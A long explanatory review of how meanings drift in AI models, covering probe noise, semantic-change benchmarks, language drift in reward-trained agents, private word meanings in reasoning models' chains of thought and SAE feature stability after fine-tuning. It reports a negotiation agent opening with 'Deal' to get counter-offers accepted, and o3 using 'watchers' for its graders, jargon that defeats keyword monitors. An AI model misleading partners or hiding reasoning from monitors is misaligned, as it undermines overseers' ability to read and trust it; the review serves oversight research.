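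With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts of each kind, sampling error adds about 4,096 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 8.2 to the squared length of each direction, which would otherwise be 9. The two errors are independent, so the expected cosine between the probes is roughly 9/(9 + 8.2) = 0.52. The cosine distance is therefore 0.48 even though nothing has changed and both probes have an AUROC of about 0.94. If the engineers fitted one probe before an update and another afterwards on fresh prompts, a cosine of 0.52 between them would not be evidence of drift.

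Engineers could remove this source of noise by fitting both probes to the same prompts. If the model hadn't changed and the fitting procedure were fixed, the two probes would then be identical. Training other tools can add randomness. For example, two SAEs can learn different features from the same activations, and a taught word's vector may depend on where its training starts. Engineers need to train these tools at least twice on the old model and measure how much the results differ. A difference between the old and new models is evidence that the update changed something only if it is clearly larger than the difference between runs on the old model.

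Controls like this can also help engineers choose between methods. *Time-Out* (2019) uses shuffled texts to compare how much noise different measures of change produce. But a method that never reports a change would also pass a no-change test, so engineers should also check that it can find changes they have planted. *Statistically significant detection of semantic shifts using contextual word embeddings* (2021) uses both kinds of test. It draws pairs of random samples from one collection of texts, then edits sentences so that chosen words appear in the contexts of other words, creating 500 artificial shifts in each pair.

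The same study corrects for the number of words tested. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 10,000 unchanged words would produce about 500 false positives on average. An auditor who checked every feature in a large SAE dictionary would face the same problem.

### How well the methods find real changes

Until 2020, researchers had no shared test for these methods. Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020) built one, *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, with 156 words in English, German, Latin and Swedish and texts from two periods for each language. The English texts came from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. For the three living languages, annotators read pairs of sentences containing the same word and rated how closely its meanings were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). For Latin, they compared sentences with dictionary definitions. An algorithm then used the roughly 100,000 judgments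 to group each word's uses into senses.

The contest asked systems to say whether a word had gained or lost a sense, and to rank words by how much the shares of their senses had changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. These two measures can give different results. *Eintagsfliege*, the German word for mayfly, kept both of its main senses, but the more common one became rare and the rarer one became common. It scored 0.66 for degree of change, although it had not gained or lost a sense. A feature could change in the same way if it responded to the same two topics after an update but in very different proportions.

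Thirty-three teams submitted 186 systems. The best average accuracy on the first part was 68.7%, compared with 57.6% for always answering "no change", and the best rank correlation on the second was 0.527. The system that won the first part, described in *UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues, 2020), mapped the old vectors onto the new ones and took the cosine between each word's two vectors, much as Hamilton and colleagues had done. In English it was right about 23 of the 37 words, only two more than always answering "no change". The runner-up, at 68.6%, used no alignment and compared each word's distances from a set of stable words. Contextual embeddings did worse than embeddings with one vector per word, which surprised the organisers.

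Results have since improved. Phan-Tat and colleagues cite rank correlations of 0.757 for English and 0.877 for German from a contextual model trained to compare word uses, but only −0.056 for Latin. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested the same model on seven languages, where their matching method reached an average correlation of 0.694, compared with 0.643 for the distance between average vectors.

These scores are based on short lists of words. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) calculate that an accuracy based on 37 words has a margin of error of up to 16 percentage points. They also found mistakes in the test. For example, its official answers list the German word *Seminar* as stable, but they found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from a university department towards a course.

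In *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025) argue that a method's success on a small, hand-picked list of words can't show how well it finds changes in a full vocabulary. According to Goworek and Dubossarsky, many of the highest scores in that study reflected changes of topic rather than meaning. Likewise, a drift detector that works on 40 suspect features might produce mostly false alarms on an entire SAE dictionary.

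### Where the analogy breaks down

Historical texts differ in subject and style as well as in what their words mean. Dubossarsky points out that a naive method might find a new meaning for "president" every four or eight years, when a new president takes office. A company would make the same mistake if it compared the prompts that activated a feature last month with those that activate it this month, because its users may be asking about different things.

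Engineers who have kept a model's old checkpoint can run identical inputs through the old and new versions, whereas historians cannot ask a reader from 1850 to interpret a sentence from 1990. If the prompt format is also the same, any difference beyond measurement noise comes from the model. An outside auditor can't make this comparison if the provider retires the old version before the auditor has saved its activations or scores.

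Human language changes more slowly than models do, and each change has to spread among many speakers. Old and new senses often coexist for decades, which gives people time to notice misunderstandings and lexicographers time to record the new sense. A model update can reach every user overnight, but developers can follow the change through the checkpoints they save during training. Comparing only the first and last versions, as SemEval did with its two periods, would not show when a change began or whether it partly reversed.

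We also have little reason to expect the law of conformity to hold for fine-tuning, since its explanations depend on how people learn and imitate one another. A concept that is common in a model's training data could still change a lot if the new training targets it. But the noise that made the law look stronger than it is also affects measurements of models. If a probe catches 90% of harmful prompts, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point with 2,000 test prompts but about 8 points with 50. Probes for rare dangers, such as requests about biological weapons, may therefore appear to drift more than others simply because there are fewer examples to test them on.

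## Why do words drift when agents are trained for reward?

If researchers teach two AI agents English and then reward them only for success at a shared task, the agents' words can lose their English meanings while their results improve. A person who gives a word a private meaning soon confuses other people, which helps keep human languages stable, but the two agents only have to make sense to each other. Researchers studied this "language drift" in small networks between 2017 and 2020, and more recently they have found private word meanings in the written reasoning of large language models.

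### Why the reward allows it

Most of the experiments use a two-player game. A sender sees something, such as a picture, and writes a message about it. A receiver reads the message and acts, perhaps by choosing a picture. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) write the reward as R(o, a), a formula that includes what the sender observes (o) and the receiver's action (a) but not the message.

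The agents could therefore swap the meanings of their words without losing any reward. If the sender swaps "child" and "punk" in every message, and the receiver reverses the swap before reading, the receiver recovers the original message and takes the same action, so the reward is the same in every round. Ten words allow 10! = 3,628,800 codes of this kind, which all earn the same reward even though only one of them is English.

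Nothing in the reward keeps the agents using English, so chance can be enough to make their words drift. Suppose the sender happens to write "punk" for a picture of a child, and the receiver guesses correctly from the rest of the message. The reward then makes the sender slightly more likely to write "punk" for a child next time, and the receiver slightly more likely to read it as "child". After enough repetitions, both agents use the new meaning successfully, and going back to the old one would lower their reward until both had relearned it.

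Pressure to communicate efficiently can make words drift too. In *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents*, Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2023) taught agents miniature languages in which a marker followed two-thirds of all grammatical objects, then rewarded pairs of agents for understanding each other. The agents reproduced a trade-off found in human languages, where a fixed word order tends to go with fewer such markers, so drift can follow a pattern that people would recognise.

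### Negotiation

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls. Each person had private point values for the items, totalling 10 for the whole set. The researchers trained a model to imitate these dialogues, then had it negotiate with a copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won. When they updated both copies, the dialogue drifted away from human language. They therefore updated only one copy, and followed every four reward updates with one update on human dialogues.

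With these precautions, the agent still wrote sentences that people could follow. Its perplexity on human messages, which measures how badly it predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. It beat the imitation model by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people, it scored only 4.3 points, compared with the imitation model's 4.7, and more of its negotiations ended without a deal. It had learned tactics that worked better against its practice partner than against people.

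Another version, which also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that begin this way usually come at the end, and people rarely reply by bargaining further. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use these phrases to get its offers accepted. The phrases were still ordinary English, but they no longer meant that the agent had accepted a deal.

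### Translation as a game

Drift is hard to measure exactly in a negotiation because there is no single correct message. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) solved this by using a translation game. One agent translated a French caption into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. During this stage of training, the researchers used correct English captions only to measure drift.

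They tried adding two terms to the reward. The first was log p(message) according to a language model trained on English text, which favours fluent English. The second was log p(image | message) according to a model trained to match pictures with human captions, which favours messages that fit the picture. The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. The ranges cover four language models trained on different texts.

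| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None for reward | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second agent only, with the first frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Reward and picture matching | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Reward and language model | 21.6–25.1 | 26.9–27.7 |
| Reward, language model and picture matching | 23.7–26.2 | 27.8–28.1 |

Training for reward alone raised the German score by 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. In one trained pair, the first agent wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions that called for "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. The second agent still translated it correctly as *Kind*, the German for "child".

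In the table, the language model alone recovered far more of the English BLEU score than picture matching did, but BLEU depends heavily on surface form, and the gains differed by type of word. With the language model, the share of determiners (words such as "the") that the first agent reproduced rose from 57% to 72%. The share of nouns barely moved, from 38% to 39%, and the share of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. Adding picture matching raised nouns to 43% and adjectives to 33%. In one example, the agent produced "a old man in a jacket" with the language model alone, and with picture matching added it also described the jacket as black, as in the original.

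A penalty for unnatural text cannot protect meaning by itself because the language model's score, p(message), depends only on the message. A fluent sentence about the wrong thing still scores high. For example, Lee and colleagues note that two agents might use a sentence about democracy to mean two elephants and a lion. The picture-matching score also depends on the image, and its model learned from human captions, so calling a child a punk lowers the score even if the receiver understands it. They saw some swaps like "punk" with the language model alone, but none when they also used the picture-matching score.

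Pictures can only help fix the meanings of words for things they show, such as "child" and "black". A photograph can't show whether an answer is deceptive, so the outside check for a label like "deceptive" would probably have to come from people's judgments or from the consequences of what a model did.

### True sentences with private meanings

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, messages become ungrammatical, and in semantic drift, they no longer fit what they describe. In pragmatic drift, a person draws a different conclusion from a message than the trained partner does. In the experiment, a sender described one of two cartoon scenes and a receiver had to pick the right one, so guessing would succeed half the time. Lazaridou et al. tested the senders with their training partners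 and with people. Each human figure below comes from 400 judgments, with a margin of error of three to five percentage points.

| Sender | Success with trained partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward without learning English | 98% | 50% |
| Image captioner, not trained for reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner trained for reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captioner trained for reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
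| Frozen captioner with the best reranker | 83% | 86% |

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty reduces the reward according to how far a model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. In its usual form, the penalty at each position in a text is Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)), where p(w) is the new probability of a word, q(w) is the old one and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. In this experiment, the penalty stopped the worst structural drift. One message written without it mostly repeated the word "camping", while the sender trained with it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but false. People still did worse with this sender than with the plain captioner, which had never practised the game.

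The average penalty can stay small even when a model swaps two words. Suppose the original model gives "child" a probability of 0.5 and "punk" 0.001 at some position, and the new model exchanges the two. The penalty at that position is about 3.1, but if this happens at one position in 1,000, it adds only 0.003 to the average. A harmless change of style that raised one word's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 at every position, taking the difference evenly from the other words, would add 0.02, over six times as much. The penalty does discourage swaps that bring no reward, which a reward for the task alone would not do. But agents will still make a swap that increases the reward by more than the penalty, and a developer who watches only the average may not notice.

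The best sender in the table used a reranker. A frozen captioner proposed 20 captions for each picture, and a small additional network learned from the reward which one to send, by estimating how likely each was to lead a listener to the right picture. Training could change which caption the sender chose, but not how the captioner used words. People did significantly better with this sender than with the plain captioner. Semantic drift was still possible, though. Another reranker chose "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground, apparently using "tree" to mean "ground".

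Lazaridou and colleagues then tested whether meanings could shift even when every message was fluent and true. They replaced the captioner's proposals with captions people had written for the target picture. When they used the reward to train only the reranker, the trained partner succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When they also used it to train both agents' image-processing networks, the partner's success rose to 96% while people's fell to 88%. In one case the sender chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People had to guess, but the partner picked the right one. The agents had apparently settled on an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow.

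Checking such messages for grammar or truth would reveal nothing wrong. The researchers could see the problem only by comparing the choices that people and the trained partner made when given the same messages. Freezing the listener helps prevent the problem, as Lewis and colleagues found with their negotiator. When Lazaridou and colleagues used a listener fixed in advance to train the sender with the KL penalty, its success with people rose from 69% to 75%, but one of the other senders did slightly worse with the fixed listener.

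### Going back to human language during training

The negotiation experiment mixed human dialogues into training to keep the agents' language from drifting. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, tested when this data helps most. With a fixed number of human examples, agents did best when they learned from all of them before practising with each other. Agents that invented a language first and learned the human one afterwards needed more examples.

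A toy version of the game with ten words suggests why. When the agents learned the human meanings of some words before practising, the remaining words had to take the remaining meanings. When they practised first, later lessons corrected only the words that were taught. Some of the other words kept their invented meanings, so two words could stand for the same thing and the language no longer worked. Repairing a few important labels after a vocabulary has drifted could create the same kind of clash with the labels left alone.

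In the harder game with real photographs, agents that learned from people once and then only practised did much worse than agents that alternated between learning from people and practising. Most rounds of practice temporarily lowered performance in English, but the next round of human examples more than made up for the loss.

Lu and colleagues developed a method, seeded iterated learning, that needs no further human data after the start. It repeats three steps:

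1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher, and train the teacher for reward for a limited time.
2. Have the teacher write messages for many examples.
3. Train the student to imitate these messages, again for a limited time, and use it as the starting point for the next round.

The student tends to pick up the teacher's regular habits before its oddities, so each round removes much of the new drift. After most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. In the translation game, ordinary training for reward raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. Mixing in human examples could also stop the drift, but when they were given enough weight to do so, the German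 score was 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning.

When the researchers stopped the procedure after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the English score began to drop sharply each time, so the earlier rounds had not made the language any more stable. The procedure also has no outside check on meaning, and the agents still drifted on rare words. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that agents trained this way predicted human text less well, while agents trained on a mixture of reward and human examples could collapse late in training. It combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

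### Written reasoning in large language models

All these agents were small networks by today's standards, and most of them learned alongside a partner. A modern reasoning model usually has no partner. It writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and developers often reward it only for the final answer. The model reads its own earlier reasoning as it generates each new token, so training changes the writer and the reader together, as in the experiments where both agents learned. One would therefore expect the same freedom to reassign words.

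The clearest evidence of this drift comes from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which follows the older reasoning model o3 through reinforcement learning. As training went on, o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading it from outside the task. "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research organisation, also took on various meanings related to deception, evaluation and alignment. In five tests, o3 used it more often than "OpenAI".

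The private senses were difficult to find and took extensive manual review. Comparing word frequencies with ordinary web text easily picks out strange repetitions of "disclaim" or "overshadows", but "scoreboard" may look normal in its sentence. The researchers also couldn't simply have written a glossary. According to *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, the model's odd words changed meaning with context and never settled into stable definitions.

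Some reasoning becomes hard to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* covers 14 models and reports that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more readable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, so a reader who knew the language could still follow them.

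The blogger 1a3orn disputes that such oddities are the start of a new language. In *The unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn examines the clipped reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2, where a length penalty encourages brevity. If the model were inventing a more efficient code, its abbreviations should save tokens, but often they don't. "Dog" is one token, while "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, but 89 with the words written out. The model also made a Chinese spelling mistake that people make when they type by sound. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the hurried notes of human writers.

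This is good evidence about where the shorthand came from, but weaker evidence about what reward does to language when nothing else constrains it, because DeepSeek also rewarded V3.2 for keeping to one language, which encouraged readable reasoning. *Training Qwen 1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* offers some support for 1a3orn's view from a smaller model. It reports that about 4,000 steps of training that rewarded unreadable reasoning did not produce any unreadable reasoning that was also useful.

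The main disagreement about other models is in the comments on 1a3orn's essay. One commenter, apparently a co-author of the OpenAI study, argues that reinforcement learning makes meanings drift by default, and that readable reasoning is grounds to suspect the developer trained the model to produce it. Anthropic, for example, trained directly on the reasoning of its earlier Claude models, and later models learned from examples of that reasoning. On this view, the readability of Claude's reasoning is weak evidence of what reward alone would do.

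Another commenter replies that this explanation could account for any result, because readable reasoning would count as a sign of hidden training and unreadable reasoning as a sign of drift. This commenter finds o3 much stranger than models from many other developers, even though some of those models are more capable and probably had more reinforcement learning. The history of o3 also makes it hard to assume that training on the reasoning text keeps it readable. Both commenters accept that o3's private senses of words appeared before its later safety training, and that its strings of repeated words came mostly from that training, which put direct pressure on its reasoning.

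Public evidence cannot yet settle how common drift is, because developers rarely disclose what training they gave the reasoning itself. The two sides disagree less about whether models give ordinary words special senses, which is the kind of change that matters most for a concept vocabulary. 1a3orn would not be surprised if models did this, for example by using "watchers" to mean a grader, but regards it as jargon that falls far short of a new language. Jargon is enough to defeat a monitor that searches the reasoning for "grader" or "evaluation". It is also a problem for developers who want a cheaper, weaker model to do the monitoring, because the stronger model's reasoning has to make sense to the weaker one, which *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* calls weak-to-strong legibility.

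## Do labelled internal features survive fine-tuning?

Training that gives a model's written words private meanings may also change its internal features. Even without fine-tuning, two SAEs trained on the same model can differ in most of their features. So if engineers train a second SAE on the fine-tuned model and compare it with the original, differences alone don't show that the original labels no longer hold.

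### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. Features come in no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this once using the features' directions and once using the weights that determine when each feature is active. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

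By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. An engineer who saw the first feature disappear after an update might conclude that the model no longer represented these citations, even though only the SAE had changed.

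SAE training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features, and many different dictionaries achieve this about equally well. Suppose a group of texts produces activations spread evenly over a plane. A dictionary can cover the plane with several directions, and the same directions all rotated by one angle within the plane would cover it just as well. The SAE's starting weights determine which set it learns.

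Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction. Although these individual features were not reproducible, together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run.

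This is mildly reassuring for oversight, since labels for broader meanings seem more likely to be stable. But GPT-2 is small and old, and Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger models and larger dictionaries. Most studies of updates avoid the problem by applying the old dictionary to the new model or training one dictionary on both.

### The old dictionary on the new model

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the old dictionary in *Feature Drift*. They studied six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, each made up of a base model and the chat model its developer fine-tuned from it. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on ordinary web text at each of three depths in every base model, then measured how much of the variation in activations the SAE failed to explain in other settings.

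With the base model, switching from web text to chat conversations increased the unexplained share by about 5%. Then switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. The old SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models. The Qwen SAEs lost very little, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data.

The dictionaries survived fine-tuning as measured by reconstruction, but on some tokens many of the active features changed. Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same web text and selected the tokens where the models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of the total. For these tokens, the number of features active in both models was 10% to 50% of the number active in at least one. Since the SAEs use 100 features per token, the two models shared about 18 active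 features at 10% overlap and about 67 at 50%.

The SAEs still described the chat models' activations fairly well on these tokens, with a squared error of 30% to 70% of the squared distance between the two models' activations. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features active in new places, which they call feature drift.

One study examined refusal in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. For each model, it listed the 64 features whose activity just before the reply rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists. An intervention experiment showed that the features on the chat model's list help cause refusals.

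If an auditor had labelled the 64 features that best indicated a harmful request in the base model, 59 of them would no longer be among the best 64 after chat training, even though the dictionary still fitted the model well. So a dictionary can keep fitting a real model after its labels have gone out of date, as in the earlier hypothetical example.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning. The chat model received each instruction in its chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends, while the base model received plain text, so some features may have changed because of the format. The 59 features may also still respond to harmful instructions, but less strongly than other features do.

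*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports a similar mismatch after much smaller updates. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and applied an SAE trained on the original model. After 2,000 examples of a logical inference task, activations at a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original model's. The cosine similarity between the old and new SAE feature activations fell to 0.740 after 400 examples and 0.557 after 2,000. Early layers changed less.

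Two vectors of the same length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length. A feature stays off until its input crosses a threshold, so a shift of this size can switch many features on or off. Chopra found that some of the features that switched had no apparent connection to the task, so engineers cannot safely recheck only the labels related to the new training. However, Chopra measured the change on new examples of the same tasks, where it was probably largest.

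### Damage from rounding alone

To judge how much of this change reflects learning, engineers would need a control in which the activations shift but the model learns nothing new. Quantization comes close, because it only rounds the weights. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied frozen SAEs to Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M before and after rounding, and counted a feature as surviving if its old and new activations on the same text had a correlation above 0.9. The table also gives the change in perplexity (lower is better).

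| Bits per weight | Gemma features surviving | Gemma perplexity | Pythia features surviving | Pythia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | +2.6% | 98% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81% | −5.6% | 86% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51% | +4.0% | 62% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 28% | +17.7% | 38% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12% | +46.1% | 15% | +371.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than before, yet 19% of its features fell below the cut-off. A team that checked only perplexity would have approved this version. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 4.0% when Duan's test split the text into short blocks, but fell by 3.5% when the test gave the model more of the preceding text.

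Most of the features that failed at 6 bits had degraded but were still recognisable, and none in Gemma had a correlation below 0.5. The survival figures depend heavily on the cut-off. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survive with a cut-off of 0.8, but only 44% with 0.95. Correlation also ignores scale, so a feature that became exactly twice as active on every token would count as surviving.

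Features with weak signals were the least likely to survive. In Gemma at 6 bits, only 5% of the features in the quarter with the lowest peak activations survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Rare features were no more likely to be lost than common ones once Duan accounted for signal strength. A simple formula based on four statistics from the original model predicted, with an AUROC of 0.97, which Gemma features would survive. Engineers could therefore list the labels most at risk before compressing a model.

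Duan simulated the simplest kind of rounding. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ reduce rounding errors more carefully, so they would probably damage fewer features at 4 bits. Duan also didn't test whether steering with the features still worked. Even so, the results suggest that some of the change in active features after fine-tuning is a general effect of disturbing the activations. The fine-tuning studies used different measures, so Duan's figures can't be subtracted from theirs.

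### Looking for new features with crosscoders

A frozen dictionary contains only the old model's features. If chat training created a new concept, the old SAE could only represent it as a mixture of old features or leave it in the reconstruction error. A crosscoder avoids this limit because it learns from both models. Each feature has a single activation f for a given text but two directions, d_base and d_chat, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct the two models' activations. Researchers treat a feature as shared if its two directions have similar lengths, and as specific to the chat model if the length of d_base is close to zero.

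Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original crosscoder training method makes many shared concepts look new. To limit the number of active features, the method adds a penalty of f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for each feature to the squared reconstruction error, and this penalty causes two kinds of mistake.

A crosscoder can wrongly treat a concept as absent from the base model, an error the researchers call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 3 units to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, and the penalty is 1 per unit. For the chat model, including the concept adds a penalty of 3, while leaving it out adds a squared error of 3² = 9. The base model's penalty would be 0.4, which is larger than the squared error of 0.4² = 0.16 from leaving the concept out. The crosscoder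 therefore drops the concept from the base model, and the feature looks as if chat training had created it.

The other mistake is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and one or more base-only features. The penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones, so training does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only features with a cosine similarity of 1.

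To detect both mistakes, they measured how much each chat-only feature helped explain the base model's activations. In Gemma-2-2B, the original method produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed this test. They then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of texts. A concept split into two features counts twice toward that number, and the rule does not directly penalize the length of a direction. Most of the resulting chat-only features passed the test.

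One of these features responds when a user states something false, and another responds to questions about the model's own experiences. The second feature's activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" A dictionary trained on the base model might have no good label for either feature.

The list of chat-only features leaves out some of what chat training changed. The researchers inserted everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference between the models into the base model's activations, then ran these through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions for the first few tokens of a reply, but only 59% over whole replies. 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat-template markers, so many of them may reflect the format of a conversation more than its content.

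### Reused or new?

Galichin and colleagues see fine-tuning as mainly reusing existing features, and they cite other studies in support. In one, a feature for a "misaligned persona" already existed in a base model and grew stronger when the model was fine-tuned on harmful data. In another, researchers found a direction in a base model that makes reasoning models go back and correct themselves. Crosscoder studies have instead emphasised features that appear only after fine-tuning.

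Each method is biased towards a particular result. A frozen base dictionary can describe a chat model only in terms of old features, so using one will tend to make features look reused. A good fit is also weak evidence that the features are the right ones, because 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can approximate many things. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with ones whose directions are partly frozen at random values. The partly random SAEs explained 70% of the variance, compared with 81% for fully trained ones, and did nearly as well when researchers used single features as probes.

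Crosscoders have the opposite bias. Suppose, as before, that after an update a "legal contracts" feature also becomes active on recipes. A crosscoder gives each feature the same activation in both models, so it cannot represent a feature that is active on recipes only in the new model. It would probably keep a shared feature for contracts and add a recipes feature specific to the new model, even though the model was reusing an old direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active on different texts.

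Fine-tuning probably both reuses old features and adds new concepts, with reuse more common. The 9% gap between the old SAEs and those trained on chat models could partly reflect new concepts. It may understate them, because Galichin and colleagues trained the chat SAEs on only a quarter as much text. The distinction matters for choosing a repair. Engineers can discover an old feature's new use by re-examining the texts that activate it, but rechecking every old label may never reveal a new concept.

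The balance also depends on how developers train the model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes a method for fine-tuning image models with a penalty for adding or removing SAE features. The resulting models kept more of their old features than models fine-tuned with a standard penalty, and mostly changed how strongly each one was active. In one example, the fine-tuned model correctly recognised a pirate ship by strengthening its "pirate ship" feature, while its "schooner" feature weakened but stayed active.

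Experiments that train a model on a single narrow topic may also be poor guides to ordinary updates. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 such models. Even on unrelated web text, the average difference between the old and new activations on the first few tokens often revealed the training topic. A model trained on false facts about baking showed traces of words such as "culinary". Such a constant shift could switch frozen features on or off in any kind of text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift, so broad chat training may cause less of it than Chopra's single-task updates did.

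### How features form and change during pretraining

To find out when features change, researchers have followed them through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Several open models come with many saved checkpoints from this stage.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. They estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb form, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". They then calculated how each feature's total effect was divided among the checkpoints.

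Pythia's accuracy on this task rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed stable until training ended at 286 billion, but its features kept changing. Early in training, many of the important features responded to particular fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans". Later ones responded to grammatical categories, and a feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the final checkpoint. A feature for the word "woman" had 55% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at the end.

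Features also merged. At an early checkpoint, BLOOM, a multilingual model, had a feature for main verbs in English alone. As training continued, features that worked across several languages replaced many of these single-language ones. Some labels from the early checkpoint would have needed broadening, even after the model's test scores had stopped improving. These results may not apply to concepts such as deception, because they come from a narrow set of grammar tasks and people chose the labels by reading examples.

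Tests of outputs can also suggest that a model learned a concept later than it did. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the readout, the final table of weights that turns an activation into a score for each next token. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B scored "is" above "are". When the researchers combined the same activation with the readout from the end of training, "are" scored higher. The activation already contained the information needed to choose "are", but the early readout could not use it.

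He and colleagues fitted one dictionary to the readouts of 32 checkpoints, so each feature kept the same number throughout. They found that the Pythia readouts reorganised most sharply between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues instead used separate SAEs for seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched features by the texts that activated them. They also found rapid early change, with features appearing, disappearing and reorganising about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards, although some of these changes may come from retraining the SAEs.

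About 50 features in each model remained stable through most of training. Removing all of them from the smaller model made its predictions much worse, while removing a similar number of narrow features had almost no effect. Nearly all of the damage came from removing 19 features without a clear label, many of which responded to fragments of characters. Removing the 32 with clearer labels made no measurable difference. The stability of these features therefore does little to help people who rely on labels such as "harmful request".

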